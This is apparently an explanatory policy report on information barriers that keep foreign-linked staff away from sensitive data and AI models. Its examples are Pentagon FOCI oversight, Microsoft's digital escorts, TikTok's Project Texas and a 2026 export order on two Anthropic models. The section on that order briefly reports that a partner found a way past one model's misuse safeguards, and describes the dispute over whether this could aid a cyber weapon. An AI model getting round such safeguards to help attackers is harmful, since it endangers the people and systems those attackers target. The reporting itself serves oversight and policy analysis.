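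DCSA inspects sites, authorises the computer systems that hold classified data and receives reports of suspicious contacts from companies' security staff. It therefore knows a lot about how a barrier should work, but less about everyday dealings between a subsidiary and its parent, which it mostly learns about from the company.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its 2005 report *Industrial Security* found that oversight of contractors under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) depended on the contractors to report their own foreign ties. GAO concluded that the Defense Department could not ensure its oversight was sufficient.

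The GAO audit *Industrial Security* (2026) describes a shortage of inspectors at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). Defense Department guidance generally calls for a review of each site every 12 or 18 months. In fiscal year 2023 DCSA was responsible for reviewing 9,611 sites and completed 3,618 reviews. That year it told the Pentagon that it had the resources to oversee only 25 to 30 percent of the companies with clearances, and it proposed three options for expansion. By September 2025 the Pentagon had adopted none of them, saying the proposal lacked supporting data and clear links to policy requirements. In fiscal year 2025 DCSA gained 76 industrial security staff and completed 4,634 reviews, but it oversees more than 12,500 sites.

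Problems accumulate when reviews are late. DCSA officials told GAO that for every year of delay they found 1.5 to 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities. DCSA's 2024 guidance listed among its key risks sites under FOCI that go more than 18 months without a review. GAO doesn't say how many such sites there are, so its figures show thin oversight of contractors in general but don't measure how often foreign owners get past the barriers to secrets.

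DCSA also recorded 815 security violations in fiscal year 2025. Contractors reported most of them, and most involved classified information that ended up on an unclassified system. The rules require companies to report such spills, so the total is a better measure of honest mistakes than of spying, and it would not include a document that a subsidiary secretly gave its parent company.

The Pentagon's inspector general found another weakness in the special security agreement. Existing policies set out what a national interest determination required but did not make clear who was responsible for what, according to Inside Defense.

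### Microsoft's digital escorts

Microsoft is an American company, so it needed no agreement to separate it from a foreign owner, but its workforce posed a problem. The Defense Department required anyone handling its sensitive cloud data to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident, while Microsoft used engineers around the world, including in China, to maintain its cloud.

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had worked around this requirement for nearly a decade. An engineer in China would file a request to fix something. An American with a security clearance, known as a digital escort, picked up the request and met the engineer on a video call. The engineer sent commands, and the escort pasted them into the Pentagon's system. The data there was unclassified, but some of it directly supported military operations.

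One contractor, Insight Global, had a team of about 50 escorts who handled hundreds of these exchanges with China-based staff each month. It advertised the job with pay from $18 an hour. The main requirement was a secret-level clearance, and technical skills were only "highly preferred". An escort on the team told ProPublica that they trusted that the engineers weren't malicious but couldn't tell whether they were. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, agreed that an escort would not notice a harmful script with an innocent name, though he thought the damage it could do was limited.

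Cost was a major reason for the design. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who negotiated with the government, said defence officials had raised the possibility of hiring Americans to maintain the cloud directly. He told ProPublica that Microsoft would not consider it because the extra labour costs would have made the move to the cloud too expensive for the government. Several people involved said they had warned Microsoft about the risk. In 2024 a former Insight Global contractor complained to the Pentagon. An inspector general's office there interviewed him, closed the case and referred the matter to management.

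Microsoft replied that its global staff had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems". It said that escorts received specific training, that an internal process called Lockbox reviewed requests, and that automated code reviews checked for vulnerabilities. It also said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. But the security plan it gave the Defense Department in 2025 didn't mention foreign engineers or operations in China, according to a copy ProPublica obtained.

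ProPublica found no attack carried out through an escort session, and said it was difficult to know whether one had ever occurred. Its evidence about the escorts' skills comes from interviews, some anonymous, rather than from a test of what escorts could catch. Still, people who built the system and people who worked in it described the same weakness.

### The Pentagon's response

Microsoft announced within days that it would stop using engineers in China for this work, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a two-week review of the Pentagon's cloud contracts, according to HSToday's *Microsoft to Stop Using Engineers in China for Tech Support*. In August Hegseth said the department had sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust". He also required an outside audit of the programme, including the code Chinese nationals had submitted, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon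 terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems*. A separate investigation would examine whether the engineers had done any harm.

In September, the Pentagon issued new rules that allow only staff from "non-adversarial countries" to work on its cloud systems and require escorts to be technically qualified in the particular code or system, ProPublica found. Suppliers must also log each command, along with the names and countries of origin of the escort and the engineer. The Pentagon therefore kept escorting, although Hegseth had said in July that foreign engineers from any country should never have access.

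In December 2025 Congress enacted a ban, but accounts of its scope differ. ProPublica and Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describe a ban on people located in China and other adversary countries. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), written just before the president signed the bill, describes a ban on those countries' citizens, even when Americans supervise them. The difference matters to a contractor because a ban by location would stop an American working in Shanghai but not a Chinese citizen working in Seattle, while a ban by citizenship would do the reverse.

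The law required the defence secretary to brief Congress by June 1, 2026 and then every year for three years. In December 2025 the Pentagon did not answer ProPublica's question about the progress of its audit and investigation. ProPublica reported that Microsoft had also used escorts in a cloud for civilian agencies and would not say whether it would keep using them for the Pentagon. According to the Online News Association's summary, reporting in 2026 examined how federal reviewers had missed the problem for so long and found that they deferred to Microsoft even when they had serious concerns.

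### What an escort can stop

Microsoft's statement that its engineers had no direct access may be true, but it gives little comfort because the engineer decided what the computer would do and the escort typed the commands.

An escort with little training can still prevent some misuse. The engineer never holds a password and can't connect or browse files without a witness. Erickson said that the escorts' main task was to keep engineers from seeing passwords and customer data, and that their presence created a recording. These measures are useful against a curious or careless engineer. The recording may also help investigators after an attack, if someone who understands the commands reads it.

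Someone who doesn't know how a firewall works can't easily tell a command that repairs it from one that opens a hidden route into the network. An escort can block the harmful command only if they understand the work well enough to recognise it. The US standards body NIST had already recommended "technically qualified" escorts for maintenance in restricted government offices. Microsoft's escorts had security clearances, which are evidence of trustworthiness, but often lacked the technical competence.

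Competent escorts are expensive because someone who can judge a specialist's every command could do much of the specialist's job, which removes much of the saving. The variety of the work adds to the problem, since an escort may see a firewall update in the morning and an unfamiliar database fault in the afternoon. An AI company letting an outside engineer near its weights would do better to limit the visit to a few tasks the escort knows well and to test any new code on a separate system beforehand. The SL5 standard for protecting model weights has its own escort rules.

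Even an expert escort can't stop an engineer who maintains a system from learning how its owner arranged and defended it. Stefanik (2025), in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8*, a proposal in the House of Representatives, tried to cover this by counting knowledge of system settings, network design and security controls as "indirect access". For an AI company, the equivalent would be algorithmic insights, which an engineer could pick up while fixing something else.

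### Could a foreign-owned AI company work behind such a barrier?

The US government enforces the FOCI rules through contracts. A company that refuses an agreement loses its clearance and therefore its classified work. An AI company that does no classified work has no clearance to lose, and its weights are not classified merely because they are valuable.

On May 7, 2026, the Defense Department proposed a rule that would extend checks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) to more contracts. Federal Register's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2026) invited comments until July 6. The rule would cover unclassified defence contracts above $5 million but exempt commercial products and services, according to DLA Piper's *DoD proposes major expansion of FOCI requirements to uncleared contractors* (2026). Cloud computing and access to AI models are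 often sold as commercial services, so the exemption could leave out many cloud and AI suppliers. DLA Piper warns, however, that the requirements could be extended to commercial products.

If the government did have that leverage, a foreign-owned cloud supplier would be the easier case. Its American subsidiary could run its own data centres under a special security agreement, with its own administrators and a network closed to the parent. But the subsidiary would still depend on the parent's software, and its staff would face the same problem as Microsoft's escorts, because they would need to understand the code in every update before installing it. TikTok also had this problem, because its app was built on its Chinese parent's code.

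An AI developer would be harder to separate from a foreign parent. A radar company's parent can earn its profits without seeing the radar, but an AI developer's parent may have bought it for its models and research. A proxy agreement could deny the parent both. However, the regulation requires a company under a proxy agreement to be financially independent of its owner, and a developer that relies on its parent for billions of dollars of computing would struggle to meet that condition. Under a special security agreement, the parent could keep supplying chips and money, but researchers on the two sides would have strong reasons to exchange ideas, which are much harder to list in an affiliated operations plan than shared services.

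Congress has preferred to exclude companies whose owners are in the countries that worry the Pentagon most. Section 1532 of the same December 2025 law bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using AI systems from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, including those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The defence secretary can grant waivers case by case, for purposes such as scientific research.

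## How TikTok tried to keep American users' data from its Chinese parent

TikTok is a video app that more than 170 million people in the United States use each month. Its parent, ByteDance, is based in Beijing, and Chinese law requires companies to help the state's security agencies and keep that help secret. American officials feared that China could use the app to gather information about Americans or to influence which videos they saw. To address these fears, TikTok began building an information barrier in 2021, called Project Texas, between its American operation and the rest of the ByteDance group. It is the largest public attempt so far to keep data from colleagues in a foreign-controlled group.

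The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, put pressure on TikTok. According to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2024), CFIUS concluded in August 2020 that TikTok could not reduce the danger enough, and President Trump ordered its parent, ByteDance, to sell the assets behind the American app. ByteDance sued, and the two sides paused the case to negotiate. In August 2022 TikTok made its last offer, a draft national security agreement. The government never signed it, but TikTok carried out parts of it.

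### The design of Project Texas

TikTok moved the staff who could open American users' data, or decide which videos to take down, into a new subsidiary called TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS). According to Lawfare, the plan was for USDS's board to report to CFIUS, not ByteDance. David Newman, then the second-ranking official in the Justice Department's National Security Division, described the draft agreement's terms in a sworn declaration of July 2024, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024). The government would approve USDS's three directors and its senior managers, and USDS could not hire anyone who had previously had a relationship with ByteDance. But TikTok's American company would still own USDS, and ByteDance would fill two of the five seats on that company's board.

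Oracle, an American cloud company, would store the data and run the gateways through which anything entered or left. ByteDance's engineers would keep writing the app's source code, but they would send each update to a "transparency center", where Oracle would review it before it reached American users. Oracle would also compile the source code into the program that runs on a phone and deliver it to the app stores, according to CyberScoop. That way ByteDance could not show the reviewers one version and ship another.

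The draft sorted data into three classes.

| Class | What it covered | Could it go to ByteDance? |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | Usernames, passwords and other personal information about American users | Only under "limited access protocols" |
| Excepted | Data that users had agreed to share, certain defined fields, and encrypted contact details used for routing | Yes |
| Public | Whatever users had made public or other users could generally see | Yes |

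The access protocols were broad. Newman said they covered fraud, foreign influence campaigns, suicide attempts, lawsuits and checks on which country a user was in. He added that data for engineering, business metrics and online shopping would be sent to China at regular intervals. Because every class of data had a permitted route to ByteDance, Oracle couldn't simply block traffic and would have had to judge what each transfer was for.

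According to TikTok's timeline, Oracle began storing all new American traffic in the summer of 2022. In October 2022, TikTok cut off access to Oracle's cloud for everyone outside USDS. Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Will 'Soon' Grant Oracle Full Access to Code, Algorithm* (2023) reported that, as of May 22, 2023, Oracle had not yet started monitoring the gateways and TikTok was promising to give it full access to the source code "soon". TikTok therefore controlled the gateways for at least seven months without Oracle monitoring them.

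### Auditors, managers and journalists

A U.S. House committee collected press reports that employees in China had repeatedly accessed non-public data about American users. TikTok responded that it now stored sensitive data in the United States and controlled who could access it.

In December 2022, ByteDance admitted that its employees had obtained journalists' data. They did so during an internal investigation, according to Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga*. The Department of Justice (2024), citing Forbes, told the appeals court that several employees had tracked multiple journalists and a small number of people connected to them through their TikTok accounts. The employees used IP addresses, which show roughly where a device is. A witness had told Congress that the aim was to find the journalists' sources. ByteDance fired four internal auditors, and TikTok said the affair violated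 company policy.

Newman treated the case as a sign that ByteDance's staff still had extensive access to the American operation after USDS was created. This is less certain because his declaration dates the dismissals but not the tracking, which may have happened before TikTok closed Oracle's cloud to outsiders. Newman also acknowledged that ByteDance had signed no agreement, so it was not obliged to guarantee the unit's independence to the government.

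The culprits' jobs matter more than the date because auditors have to open files that other people can't. A parent company that audits its own subsidiary therefore has an ongoing reason to seek access to data behind the barrier. In July 2024, Newman still understood that audits of USDS took place in China.

Managers could get around the barrier too. According to the Department of Justice, the Wall Street Journal reported in January 2024 that TikTok managers sometimes told employees to share users' data with ByteDance without going through official channels. An employee can refuse, but the manager asking may decide their next promotion. A later reorganisation put almost every major function, from advertising sales to online shopping, under ByteDance veterans, EMARKETER reported, and some meetings switched to Chinese with live translation. In an internal memo, TikTok presented the change as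 a way to become more efficient and grow faster.

Christopher Simkins, an expert witness for TikTok, argued that past incidents did not matter if no one could still exploit the app once the whole agreement was in force. He was willing to assume that China was a serious threat, but he thought the agreement would close off the routes that worried the government. This is a fair reply to a complaint about old file permissions, but a weaker one to the reports about managers, because even an agreement in full force would have depended on the same people to follow it.

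### A chat program run from China

TikTok's staff used Lark, ByteDance's workplace chat system. USDS had its own copy, which ran in an Oracle data centre in the United States. Two former employees told Fortune (2024) that the team rarely used this copy because colleagues elsewhere in TikTok couldn't access it. The team instead used the shared version, which ByteDance controlled from China.

Newman, who had read reports of law enforcement interviews, said the interviewees gave a similar account. Employees had pasted significant amounts of restricted American data into Lark chats while resolving everyday problems. The data was then stored on servers in China, where ByteDance's staff could open it. Around 2022 TikTok began an internal project to find and remove it. The interviewees also described a search tool that let employees in both countries collect information in bulk about users based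 on what those users had said about subjects such as abortion, gun control and religion.

This evidence is weaker than ByteDance's admission about the journalists. Newman was summarizing unnamed people on behalf of the side opposing TikTok in court, and at least one of Fortune's sources was anonymous. But both accounts describe the same kind of leak, which can happen without a spy. An employee authorised to see a user's record sends it to a colleague who can fix the problem, in whatever chat that colleague uses. Gateways around Oracle's servers may do little to stop an authorised employee from copying out text by hand.

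Banks also have trouble with informal conversation, but their compliance staff control the chat system they search. USDS employees used Lark, which was controlled by ByteDance, the company the barrier was meant to keep out. ByteDance told the negotiators that they would go on using it even under the agreement. TikTok described its American and global apps as highly integrated, with teams spread across several countries, so USDS could hardly have stopped using Lark. A unit can't do its job without talking to the people who write its software, and its staff won't use a separate chat system that those people can't join.

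### Two billion lines of code

The government told TikTok on March 6, 2023 that the draft was not good enough and that ByteDance would have to sell. The government's lawyers explained why in July 2024, after Congress had passed a law requiring a sale.

Their most striking argument was about the size of TikTok's source code, which ByteDance had told the government in 2022 ran to 2 billion lines. Windows has about 50 million. Oracle estimated that it would need three years to review the code even if nobody changed it, and ByteDance changed it regularly.

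TikTok replied that Oracle could speed up the work with standard industry methods, and that the draft required a first review within 180 days. Reviewing the code in three years would mean covering about 1.8 million lines a day, and doing it in 180 days would mean about 11 million. People can't read code that fast, so TikTok must have meant automated scanning with close reading of selected parts. That can catch known kinds of flaws, but it is less likely to catch a weakness that the code's author designed to look like an ordinary mistake.

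Newman's other argument would hold even if Oracle checked every line of code. TikTok employees can use a feature called heating to push a chosen video to more viewers, and users can't see when this has happened. The same code can promote a cooking video or propaganda. Similarly, outside monitors could see that a batch of American data had gone to ByteDance for engineering work, but they couldn't tell whether the transfer was proper or see what ByteDance did with the data afterwards. TikTok offered to anonymise some of the data, but the government cited a 2019 study which found that 15 demographic attributes are enough to re-identify 99.98 percent of Americans in any dataset.

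Simkins countered that the agreement would let the government see more of TikTok's operations than of any other large social network's. That may well be true, but it didn't mean the government could verify TikTok's compliance.

TikTok also pointed to what it called a kill switch, which would have let the government suspend the app. Newman described it as a temporary stop for a list of specific violations, such as running unreviewed code or failing to pay Oracle. Officials could not have used it merely because they suspected China had obtained the data. They would also have had to discover a violation in time, which they doubted they could do.

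The arrangement therefore depended on trusting ByteDance. Newman contrasted the company with foreign-owned defence contractors, which work under ownership agreements and follow the rules because they want to keep profitable contracts. A company under a hostile government's control might put that government's aims before its profits.

He also described barriers that are easy to check. If a Chinese investor buys into a business beside a military base, the government can require a fence, a guard who inspects identity cards, and a camera whose footage an outsider compares with the logbook. TikTok could not offer a barrier that was so easy to check, because ByteDance trained its recommendation algorithm on the data the barrier was supposed to hold back and refused to stop. A foreign-owned AI company that shared training data with its parent would have the same problem. A barrier around model weights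 is easier to check, provided that the parent has no accepted reason to receive a copy, because an auditor can then treat any large transfer as a breach without guessing its purpose.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the law on December 6, 2024. The judges had no doubt that TikTok's measures gave some protection, and they did not find that Project Texas had failed, but they would not overrule the government's judgment that the measures fell short. Part of the government's evidence was secret, and Simkins had to respond to a redacted version.

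### Leaks on record and leaks feared

The best-documented leaks of American users' data went no further than ByteDance's own employees. They were still failures of the information barrier, which was meant to keep the data from ByteDance. ByteDance itself confirmed the case involving journalists, and former staff described the leaks through Lark and through managers.

The government's larger fear was that the data would pass from ByteDance to the Chinese state, and the public evidence for that is thin. The press reports collected by the House committee included one that Chinese agents had inspected TikTok's internal platform, but the court said its decision did not depend on such reports. The government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence of China coercing TikTok to manipulate videos in the United States, but said that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside China at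 Beijing's demand. The judges found it striking that TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content at China's direction.

The lack of evidence doesn't support either side very strongly. Chinese law forbids companies from revealing such requests, so outsiders would probably see little whether or not any had been made. The same secrecy makes it almost impossible for TikTok to disprove the fear.

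### The Irish ruling on remote access

European regulators also addressed access to user data from China. Ireland supervises TikTok's handling of data for the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). On May 2, 2025, the Irish Data Protection Commission (2025) announced a €530 million fine. According to the European Data Protection Board, €485 million was for unlawfully sending Europeans' data to China and €45 million was for not properly informing users.

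TikTok stored the data on servers in Singapore and the United States, and employees in China accessed it remotely. The regulator held that this access counted as a transfer to China, according to PPC Land. European law allows such a transfer only if the data remains about as well protected as it would be in the EU. Deputy commissioner Graham Doyle said in Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland fines TikTok €530 million for data transfers to China* that TikTok had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" that level of protection. The regulator did not have to show that any Chinese official had looked at the data. Similarly, a bank can be punished under American securities law for a weak barrier without proof of misuse.

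TikTok also had to correct its evidence to the Irish Data Protection Commission. For most of the inquiry, which began in September 2021, it said that it stored no European data in China. The Commission's *Summary of Decision of the Data Protection Commission* (2025) records that TikTok changed its account only after the regulator had circulated a draft decision to its European counterparts. According to Duball's *Ireland's DPC finalizes TikTok decision with potential data transfer ban*, a limited amount of the data had been on Chinese servers. If the earlier statements were honest, the company didn't know where its own data was, and an outside auditor who relied on its word would have been wrong for more than three years.

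The regulator gave TikTok six months to comply or stop the transfers. TechRadar's *TikTok hit by a €530 million fine in the EU* reported that TikTok rejected the decision and said it would appeal in full.

The ruling is a warning to AI companies against judging a barrier by where the server is. This matters most for training data, because anyone who can read an example on a screen has effectively taken it.

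### The American joint venture

The 2024 law required a more complete separation than Project Texas provided. The law bars any "operational relationship" between TikTok's American business and a former affiliate under a foreign adversary's control, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data. After several postponements, the sale closed in January 2026 and created TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC.

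Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX each own 15 percent of the venture, and other new investors bring the group's total to 50 percent. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold 30.1 percent and ByteDance itself 19.9 percent, according to an internal memo that TechInformed summarized. ByteDance's stake is just under the 20 percent at which the law automatically counts a company as controlled by a foreign adversary. The venture has a seven-member board, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026).

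The venture is responsible for protecting American data, securing the algorithm, moderating content and checking software, but it licenses the algorithm from ByteDance, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). It promised to retrain the algorithm, but soon after the closing a spokesperson said retraining had not yet begun, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Democratic Media Strategists Confront a New Era for TikTok*. Trump had already declared the framework a qualifying sale. *Should Europe Replicate the US TikTok Deal?* (Leerssen, 2026) reports that legal scholars doubt whether the deal complies with the law, and that the owners have not disclosed the details needed to settle the question.

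etailment's *TikTok Shop* (2026) relays a Business Insider report that ByteDance also kept the advertising and online shopping businesses. Six of the shop's seven product-category managers previously worked in China, for ByteDance or other companies, though this doesn't prove whose orders they follow. ByteDance can give them orders because the head of American shop operations reports to its e-commerce chief. TikTok said that the shop's American leadership had hardly changed in more than a year.

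The shared chat system, Lark, also stayed in use. On October 9, 2026, Politico reported that American employees still used it to work with ByteDance's international teams on new features and content moderation, according to menow.fr's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026). The company forbids them to send sensitive information through certain internal tools and says it has specific protections for data and the algorithm. But the ban depends on each employee remembering it, and employees had already put restricted data into Lark. Politico presented no proof that Chinese authorities were reading American data.

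Oracle again provides outside security, though it now owns part of the company it protects. Critics called the arrangement a rerun of Project Texas before the sale closed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Oracle's Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025). Senator Edward Markey asked Oracle to say by June 18, 2026 whether its employees would review ByteDance's source code themselves or only check that the venture had done so. He also requested the contract (Markey, 2026). Kommersant, citing The Information, reported that a House select committee plans to question TikTok at a public roundtable on December 15, 2026. The American unit's head of security was due to appear at a similar event in August, but TikTok withdrew.

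## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government barred every foreign national from two models made by the American company Anthropic, including the company's own foreign employees. The order lasted 18 days and was far wider than TikTok's barrier, which was aimed at the staff of one foreign-owned group.

On June 9, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend software against hackers.

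### The letter of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick required the company to get a government licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, according to a Bloomberg story published by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

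The White House gave executives less than 90 minutes to take the models down, according to New York Times reporting relayed in NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*. Nearly a week later, many employees still didn't know why.

Anthropic had no list of which customers were foreign nationals and could not reliably check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed internal controls on users' nationality.

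American employers have to check that each new hire may legally work, so they already have records of who is a citizen, who is a permanent resident and who is on a visa. A company could therefore enforce a nationality barrier among its employees within hours, which it couldn't do among hundreds of millions of users.

### What the government feared and what Anthropic disputed

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be true if he named a danger without giving the facts behind it. Anthropic also complained that the letter contained no specific details.

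*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes a fuller public explanation from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He thought the flaw was serious enough to help someone operate a cyber weapon.

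Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws. It objected that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a fair and open process set out in law.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several weaker models, including some from competitors, had found the same flaws. The government said it had made its own assessment but didn't publish it, so outsiders can't compare the two.

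The dispute was about what outsiders could get the model to do, and neither side's account involves a disloyal employee. The ban on foreign staff seems to have resulted from the legal tool Lutnick chose.

### From exemptions to withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on June 15. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter against the restrictions. In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the military intelligence finding and whether other public models had the same capabilities. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down.

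Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on June 26. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

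As a result, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could again use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence to use Fable 5. This makes little sense as protection against insiders, but more sense as a way to get Mythos 5 back to a few approved users while officials kept working on the public version.

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew all the controls in his first letter, including those on release to foreign nationals inside the United States, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 on July 1.

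Some accounts give a different sequence. Mayer Brown's law firm analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) puts the two letters one week apart, but they are dated two weeks apart. S&P Global (2026) describes the final step as a partial reversal, which fits what happened on June 26 but not on June 30.

To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases and promised officials earlier access to future models. None of the fixes it announced dealt with vetting foreign staff.

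### How opening a file becomes an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls on civilian technology that also has military uses. Under its deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

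If an Indian engineer on a work visa opens a company's controlled source code at a desk in San Francisco, US law treats the company as having exported the code to India, even though the code never leaves the building. If US rules require a licence to export that code to India, the company needs one before the engineer opens the file.

The rule depends on legal status. A Chinese citizen with US permanent residence is not a foreign person, but a British citizen on a temporary visa is. Someone born in Iran who became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

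The company must also have released something. BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is the mere possibility of access. An employee who works directly with model weights probably receives the technology, because the weights and architecture together make up the whole working model. A customer who types a question into Fable 5, by contrast, sees only the answer.

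BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law didn't cover it. The government could reply that a customer can extract much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions, a technique called distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

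These doubts apply mainly to customers. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export law. Since the weights never leave the company's servers, a control on them alone would affect employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. A future order limited to weights would therefore have a stronger legal basis than the June order and would apply almost entirely to insiders.

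BIS could impose one just as quickly. It sent the June order as an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence and requires no public notice or comment. BIS had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the June letter's breadth unprecedented.

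### What goes into a technology control plan

Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have employed foreign staff under the deemed-export rule for decades by using technology control plans. These written plans set out who may access controlled technology, under what conditions and with what checks. BIS guidance lists six elements of such a plan. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that every leading AI developer whose foreign employees might access controlled information should have one. The table applies the six elements to an AI company.

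| Element | What it could mean at an AI company | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | A named executive can refuse access even to a senior researcher with a deadline | Managers grant informal exceptions |
| Physical security | Badges, and separate rooms for sensitive tests | Someone hides a recorder or simply remembers |
| Information security | Permissions for each file, and logs of what people ask models and what they get back | An authorised person takes a little at a time |
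| Personnel screening | Checks that grow stricter as access grows | A foreign state recruits the person after the check |
| Training | Staff learn that a shared screen or a conversation can be a release | A deliberate thief already knows the rules |
| Self-evaluation | The company compares actual permissions with the approved list | The company has reasons to overlook its own faults |

Information security differs most from ordinary practice. A radar company can track access to its secrets by logging who opened which drawing. But an AI model can produce controlled information that was in no file, such as a working method of attack, when an employee asks the right question. A log of opened files would miss this, so Just Security recommends that companies record both the questions and the answers. That record would itself be worth stealing, because it would collect the most dangerous answers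 in one place.

The plan is strongest against mistakes. An engineer who knows that a screen share counts as an export will check who has joined the call. The plan's effectiveness against a planted insider depends largely on the screening.

### Three employees and three levels of vetting

In a hypothetical company with 2,000 employees, about 1,800 have no access to unreleased models, 180 use those models or test them for dangerous abilities, and 20 can copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards. The numbers are invented, but the three groups follow Just Security's proposal.

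A Brazilian lawyer who negotiates office leases belongs to the largest group. The company only confirms her immigration status and checks her name against government lists of restricted people.

Suppose a French microbiologist tests whether an unreleased model will explain how to make a virus more dangerous. If it does, the explanation could release controlled information to him, so the company reviews his foreign contacts. It can base its questions on section 126.18 of the US arms export regulations, which covers certain transfers of military technology. The section lists regular travel to particular countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct suggesting he might pass technology on.

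An engineer born in Ohio who moves weights between data centres gets the deepest vetting because she could do the most damage. The company adapts the government's guidelines for security clearances, which consider foreign influence, a preference for another country and money troubles. She fills in a detailed questionnaire, and the checks continue for as long as she has access. The SL5 standard has its own personnel tiers.

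A rule based only on nationality would reverse much of this. It would shut out the microbiologist and perhaps the lawyer, and require no check on the engineer.

Vetting doesn't remove the need for a licence. If the microbiologist's work reaches controlled technology, the company may have to apply for him by name, send his résumé, and keep him away from that work until BIS decides. Exceptions cover some technology for citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers citizens of China. For military technical data, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security therefore expects companies to keep some Chinese nationals out of tests designed to produce weapons-related answers, but not to bar them from models in general. So nationality still matters in a plan whose supporters want to decide most cases by contacts and conduct.

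The tiers also depend on valuable knowledge staying with the people who have formal access to it. A lawyer at lunch with researchers might hear an algorithmic insight she hasn't been vetted for.

### The case for drawing the line by nationality

Officials have argued for restricting foreign staff more in scattered remarks than in published policy. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote in court papers that Anthropic's reliance on employees with ties to China was one of the department's concerns about the company, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). Administration officials had also suggested barring foreign employees from the most capable models at American companies, The Information reported, but industry resistance kept the idea out of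 a June executive order.

These remarks have a serious argument behind them. Chinese law requires citizens as well as companies to help the security services, and an employer usually can't see that pressure or a threat to relatives in China. Asking employees about foreign contacts relies partly on honest answers, and a trained agent will have prepared false ones. Citizenship, by contrast, is on record and quick to check. Since nobody can recall stolen weights, an official might accept many unfair exclusions to prevent one theft.

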